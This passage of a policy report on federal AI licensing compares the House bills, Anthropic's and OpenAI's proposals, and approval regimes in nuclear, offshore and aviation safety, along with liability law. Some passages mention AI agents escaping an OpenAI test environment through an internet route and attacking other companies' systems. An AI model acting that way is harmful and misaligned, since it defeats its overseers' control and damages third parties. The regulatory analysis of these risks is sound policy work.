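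| When does it end? | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, which is renewable | No date set | Not settled |
| Largest daily penalty | $10 million, plus prison for wilful breach | $20 million | Not settled |

Both House bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

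Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators working inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development;
- measures to pace progress at the frontier.

The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

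If companies had to submit a risk assessment before training and the government could then block the training run, the system would resemble notification with a power to prohibit. Training could go ahead unless officials objected in time.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he thinks even Anthropic's standards of caution are far too low.

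OpenAI asked for less in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from regulating further. It would also strengthen CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, and invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. None of its three main proposals is a licence, although Altman asked for one in 2023.

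David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. In September he had dismissed the fears about AI as a "panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Political Wire also suggested that the companies might want regulation to block new competitors, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Leaders of rival companies supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but their agreement does little to refute the charge that the leading firms are protecting themselves.

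### Whether a licence would protect the largest companies

The charge is partly true of licences in general. An application that cost $5 million in tests, staff and lawyers would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.25% to a $2 billion one. A long review also hurts a company with one product more than a company with several, much as the halt at the Northern Endeavour ruined an owner that depended on a single vessel.

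Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, and both House bills do so to some extent. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would apply only to the richest developers. But a small company with a dangerous model may then escape the strictest rules, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

Regulatory capture is a weaker objection to the waiting period in Amodei's plan than to compulsory audits. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does, would slow the leaders and let their rivals catch up. Compulsory audits would be more likely to favour large companies, because much of the cost of an audit is fixed. A rule can suit Anthropic and still be worth having, so Sacks would have a better case if he objected to particular clauses instead of Amodei's motives.

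### Deciding whether a model is safe enough

No regulator has an agreed test for a safe frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a trillion-dollar catastrophe, it would pass only if the chance of catastrophe were below one in 100. The model would fail at one in 50 and pass easily at one in 1,000, but nobody can currently measure the chance well enough to tell which is right.

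Nuclear engineers have also had trouble estimating risk, even with much better data. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running, the highest estimate of the added risk of core damage was about 130 times the lowest.

One reply is to refuse approval when the applicant cannot resolve doubts about safety, as Japan's nuclear regulator did when Japan Atomic Power could not show that the fault near Tsuruga 2 was inactive. Applied strictly to AI, that rule might stop every frontier model, including many harmless ones. A regulator under pressure to avoid that result would probably lower its standard until most applications passed.

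A more promising reply is to license the things officials can check. They could refuse a licence to a company whose test environment had a route to the internet, or whose engineers could not find and stop every running agent in a drill. This licence would not certify that the model was safe. It would have given officials a reason to look at OpenAI's test environment before the agents got out, though they might not have found the flaw.

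The lack of a standard matters less for emergency powers. An official does not have to decide how safe every model should be before stopping one whose agents are attacking other companies. She still needs a standard for deciding when it can restart, and the Kill Switch Act does not provide one.

### Political abuse

An official who controls licences can hurt a company by leaving its application unread, without ever refusing it. Lawmakers could make approval automatic after a deadline, as American drug law did until 1962, but then a slow reviewer could let a dangerous product through. Abuse of a stop order is easier to see because the government has to act, and under the FRONTIER Act it also has to give reasons.

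The bill still leaves much to the judgment of one politician, the commerce secretary. He must consult the under secretary for AI security but can overrule her, and a president who disliked a company could press him to act against it. An independent commission might resist that pressure better, though Trump replaced the chairman of the NRC, which Congress had designed to be independent.

But the June order showed that officials can already restrict a developer's models without a licensing law or published criteria. A statute that required written findings, hearings and expiry dates would give officials new powers but also limit them more than they are limited now. The risk is greater with a full licence, because every company, including those that had done nothing to attract attention, would need official approval for every new model.

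### Free speech

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens. Requiring a licence to publish is the classic example. Courts have not settled whether that principle protects AI models.

Developers who publish model weights have the best free-speech argument against a licence. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule. In response to such an argument, the government could cite a 2001 decision in which another appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the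 code did rather than what it expressed.

The argument is less certain for hosted chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

If a court treated a model as speech, the procedure for stopping the model would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must be able to rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary keep a model off the market for up to 45 days. During that time, courts could hear only constitutional objections, which a developer would almost certainly raise.

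Speech law offers much less protection to an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because hacking is conduct. It also applies less to training and internal use, where the developer is not publishing anything. A licence for those stages would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than a licence for release, although it would be harder to enforce.

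## Whether approval weakens the developer's own responsibility

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The FAA has to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. In 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Cases like this feed a worry that official approval makes companies less careful. The worry combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

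1. Operators aim at the approval. They work on what the assessor will check and neglect hazards she is unlikely to notice.
2. Regulators defend what they approved. Officials who have let an installation start are slow to stop it, because a halt would expose their own mistake.
3. Approval becomes a legal shield. After an accident the company points to the approval, and the victims lose their case.

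### Who stays responsible after approval

In nuclear regulation, the operator remains responsible for safety after receiving a licence. *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued with other international bodies, states that the prime responsibility for safety rests with whoever runs the facility and cannot be delegated. The IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* adds that a company that loses its operating licence should not normally escape this responsibility. Somebody still has to look after the radioactive fuel in the reactor.

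Under British offshore law, the regulator, HSE, "accepts" an operator's safety case rather than "approves" it. Acceptance indicates that the operator's approach could control the risks if carried out as described, but it does not guarantee that the platform is safe. Many platforms also have an independent verifier, who checks critical equipment. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* explains that the verifier has no duties under those regulations. The operator must run an effective verification scheme, so it cannot easily blame the verifier if the scheme fails.

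Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, goes further and avoids approving operators' systems at all. Its officials argue that approval would blur who is responsible. But an operator still needs Havtil's consent before important steps such as drilling an exploration well or starting up a platform. By consenting, Havtil expresses confidence that the company can carry out that activity within the rules.

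| | Nuclear licence | British acceptance | Norwegian consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official decision means | The company may run the plant under set conditions | The operator's approach could control the risks if followed | The regulator has confidence in the company for this activity |
| May the operator start without it? | No | No | No |
| Who is responsible for a hidden defect? | The licensee | The operator | The operator |

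In practice, all three regulators can keep an installation shut by withholding a decision. The wording of the decision mainly affects how much officials claim to know. An assessor who accepts an approach does not have to vouch for every calculation, and the operator has a weaker excuse if a calculation proves wrong.

The choice between "approve" and "accept" does less to change how people behave. An operator that only wants to start will write its plan to satisfy the assessor whichever word she uses. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General criticised the offshore regulator for failing to make sure that companies corrected the faults it found. The regulator had refused to approve companies' systems, but this had not made its officials follow up firmly.

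### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software called MCAS to compensate for the change in handling. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time. A faulty reading set it off repeatedly on both flights that crashed, and 346 people died in total.

The FAA relied on Boeing to do much of the checking. American law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees at Boeing. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA specialists responsible for the system did not learn of the change.

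Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had been determined to avoid a requirement for pilots to train in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA imposed one. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make MCAS look unimportant, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

This is good evidence that Boeing pursued a particular regulatory result and neglected a hazard, but weaker evidence against approval itself. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, and would have wanted to launch quickly and save its customers money under any system. A company that needed no certificate could have hidden MCAS even more easily. The case against delegating checks to the developer is stronger, because the FAA relied on checks by employees of Boeing, which wanted the aircraft to pass.

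Some evidence also suggests that the FAA was slow to act against an aircraft it had certified. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes might occur over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The FAA said it was waiting for data connecting the two accidents. That may be true, but caution about evidence is hard to distinguish from reluctance to admit a mistake.

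The certificate did not protect Boeing from legal consequences. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA. That year it also accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the second crash.

### Other accidents, and studies of ordinary regulation

The oil industry provides a clearer example of documents written for approval. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, members of Congress examined the spill-response plans that federal officials had approved for companies in the Gulf of Mexico. Several plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there. BP's plan also listed a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. The companies had evidently written the plans to satisfy a requirement, and the officials who approved them had not read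 them closely.

A company can make the same mistake without an outside regulator. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards in its safety case unresolved. People had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork confirming this.

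The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima disaster is better evidence than the 737 MAX case of how officials defend earlier decisions. In the early 1990s a government commission considered whether nuclear plants should prepare for a long loss of electrical power, and it asked the power companies to help write the explanation of why this was unnecessary. In 2011 a long loss of power led to the meltdowns. The inquiry concluded that regulators and the industry had resisted stricter rules partly because new requirements would cast doubt on existing reactors and help people who were suing to close them.

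Odfjell's supervisors were similarly reluctant to punish a company whose improvement plans they had helped to shape. Officials can become attached to an operator through years of negotiation, so removing formal approval would not necessarily end this reluctance.

Accident inquiries are a poor guide to how often approval works because they examine failures and leave out successes, such as a regulator sending an aircraft back for redesign.

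Studies of ordinary regulation avoid that bias, but few of them compare a permit system with self-regulation. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry started after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than similar companies outside the programme. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported that American facilities were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators inspected them often.

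Massachusetts comes closer to a direct comparison. In the 1990s the state replaced individual environmental permits for dry cleaners, photo processors and printers with yearly self-certification and some inspections, and it reported better performance afterwards. This supports dropping permits where the rules are simple and inspectors can check a random sample of shops, but it has little bearing on a handful of companies with a hazard nobody can yet measure. Together, these studies support inspections more strongly than approval.

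### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, whether approval protects a company from lawsuits depends mostly on the statute. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products, decided a year apart, had opposite results.

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst as a doctor used it to widen Charles Riegel's artery, and Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. A 1976 law barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differed from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a verdict against the company would be such a requirement, because a jury would in effect demand a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if a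 manufacturer departs from what the agency approved.

In 1996 the court had allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker part that went through a quicker type of review, which averaged 20 hours and mainly checked that a device resembled a product already on sale. Manufacturers therefore got more protection from a thorough FDA review than from a superficial one. This makes some sense, since a jury has less reason to second-guess officials who examined the design. But it also means patients lost their right to sue over the devices the FDA considered riskiest.

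Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. A Vermont jury found that the drug's maker, Wyeth, should have given a stronger warning. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled for Levine, six to three. Congress had not barred such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and the FDA's rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so Wyeth remained responsible for its label. Two years later, the court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims, because they must copy the original label and cannot strengthen its warnings.

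An AI licence could weaken the developer's responsibility or leave it intact, depending on its terms. If a developer could not change an approved model without official consent, it could argue after an accident that the law had prevented it from adding a safeguard. That argument would fail if the licence let the developer add filters or withdraw the model at any time. Congress could also settle the question by stating that approval is no defence.

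It is unclear whether the informal arrangements of 2026 weaken a developer's responsibility. The commerce secretary said his department had helped "approve" Fable 5. No statute makes that statement a defence for Anthropic, but the company's lawyers could show it to a jury if the model caused harm. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission to release GPT-5.6, which made it harder for OpenAI to share the blame with the government.

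### Why economists combine regulation and lawsuits

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell explained when lawsuits prevent harm better than regulation does. Lawsuits work well if companies know more about their risks than officials do, because the threat of paying for harm makes a company use what it knows. They also cost little when nothing goes wrong. But they work badly if a company could not afford to pay for the harm, or if victims would struggle to prove who caused it.

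Frontier AI has features of both kinds. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $10 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million to remove the danger. Victims of a biological weapon might also never learn which model, if any, had helped to make it.

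Shavell argued for using both regulation and liability. A regulator cannot tell exactly how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too lax for the riskiest. The standard guarantees a minimum level of care from companies that expect to escape blame or could not pay for an accident. The threat of lawsuits gives the riskiest companies a reason to do more. This works only if a company that meets the standard can still lose a lawsuit, because few companies would spend money on going beyond the minimum if compliance were a complete defence.

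### Immunity for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would license private verifiers to assess the largest developers, would protect the verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. According to IAPP, the June discussion draft that preceded it also shielded them from liability. The bill does not give developers this immunity.

Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would have to prove this in federal court by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the verifier's documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case. A verifier that followed the bill's rules and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

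The exception does not cover property damage. Suppose a model caused $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack that injured nobody, and the verifier had knowingly concealed the weakness. The owners of the damaged systems could sue the developer, but not the verifier.

Without some protection from liability, there might be no verifiers. An organisation with a few hundred staff could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe or buy enough insurance against one, and California has already struggled with a shortage of AI auditors. But the bill gives verifiers more protection than that problem requires. Congress could limit a verifier's liability to a fixed sum or to the insurance it must carry, so that careless verifiers would risk money as well as their licences. Verifiers hired by developers would have a milder form of the conflict of interest that Boeing's delegated checkers had.

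The bill could still give developers an indirect defence. It does not tell courts how much weight to give a verifier's favourable report, and a developer would show one to the jury. The bill also bans new state requirements for developers, including audits. In *Riegel* the word "requirement" included a jury's verdict, so a developer might argue that the ban covers a verdict faulting its audits. That argument would probably fail, because the bill expressly preserves laws that apply to everyone, as negligence law does.

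### How California removed the shield from SB 813

California's SB 813 initially offered developers much stronger legal protection. The office of Sen. McNerney, who introduced the bill, said developers certified by a private panel would be eligible for "certain legal protections". The March 2025 version would have made certification a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

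The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems and deploys the vehicles anyway. Under the bill, if one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee also expected certifiers competing for customers to lower their standards. It feared that companies would avoid looking for problems, since a company that didn't know about a problem could not have acted intentionally.

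Supporters, including academics, saw certification as a way to keep up with a technology that changes faster than regulators can. Lawyers for consumers answered that companies did not need a special defence, because courts already let a defendant argue that it followed good standards.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Victims could overcome it with evidence to the contrary. The 2026 rewrite of the bill dropped the presumption, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

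Newsom signed a version with no shield. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Victims can therefore still show that a developer was careless, even if the developer presents such an audit in court. Missing one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, which is close to the British reason for accepting a safety case instead of approving it.

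The law does not require developers to hire an auditor. Without the legal protection, they have lost their main reason to volunteer, so the auditors may get little work unless the state makes testing compulsory, as its advisers recommended in November. Compulsory testing would solve this without taking away anyone's right to sue.

### A company's own plan as the test of care

Without official approval, a court needs another way to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, and the developer's own safety framework may be the most convenient document to use.

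Illinois bill SB 3444, as published by the state's General Assembly, would have protected a developer from liability for a critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol on the required topics and followed it before release. According to Fortune (2026), critical harms included death or serious injury to 100 or more people, even where AI had helped someone use a nuclear or biological weapon. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Experts told Fortune in April that it was unlikely to pass.

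The FDA at least examined Riegel's catheter before the law protected its maker. Under SB 3444, a developer could have gained similar protection with a plan that no official had judged, as long as the developer was not reckless. Ordinary carelessness would not have removed that protection.

Under existing negligence law, a company can be held liable even if it followed standard industry practice. In 1928 two tugs off the American coast lost barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in 1932 the appeals court judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these two tugs responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to remove a one-in-100 chance of $2 billion in damage. The expected harm is $20 million, so a court could find the developer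 careless for skipping the precaution, even if every competitor skipped it and no framework mentioned it.

Those numbers are hard to prove. An injured person would need experts to show what a careful developer would have done, and the easiest comparison would be with the companies' own frameworks. SB 53's penalties already give companies an incentive to make vague promises, and lawsuits could therefore strengthen it.

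Official minimum standards would give courts something better to compare a developer's conduct with, as long as developers could still lose a case after meeting them. The FRONTIER Act would create such standards for safety frameworks. One of its sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), has also proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). She therefore supports both of the tools that Shavell recommended.

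In September, senators were discussing another approach, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A developer would then have to defend its precautions to an official before an accident, and could not treat the official's silence as approval unless Congress allowed it.
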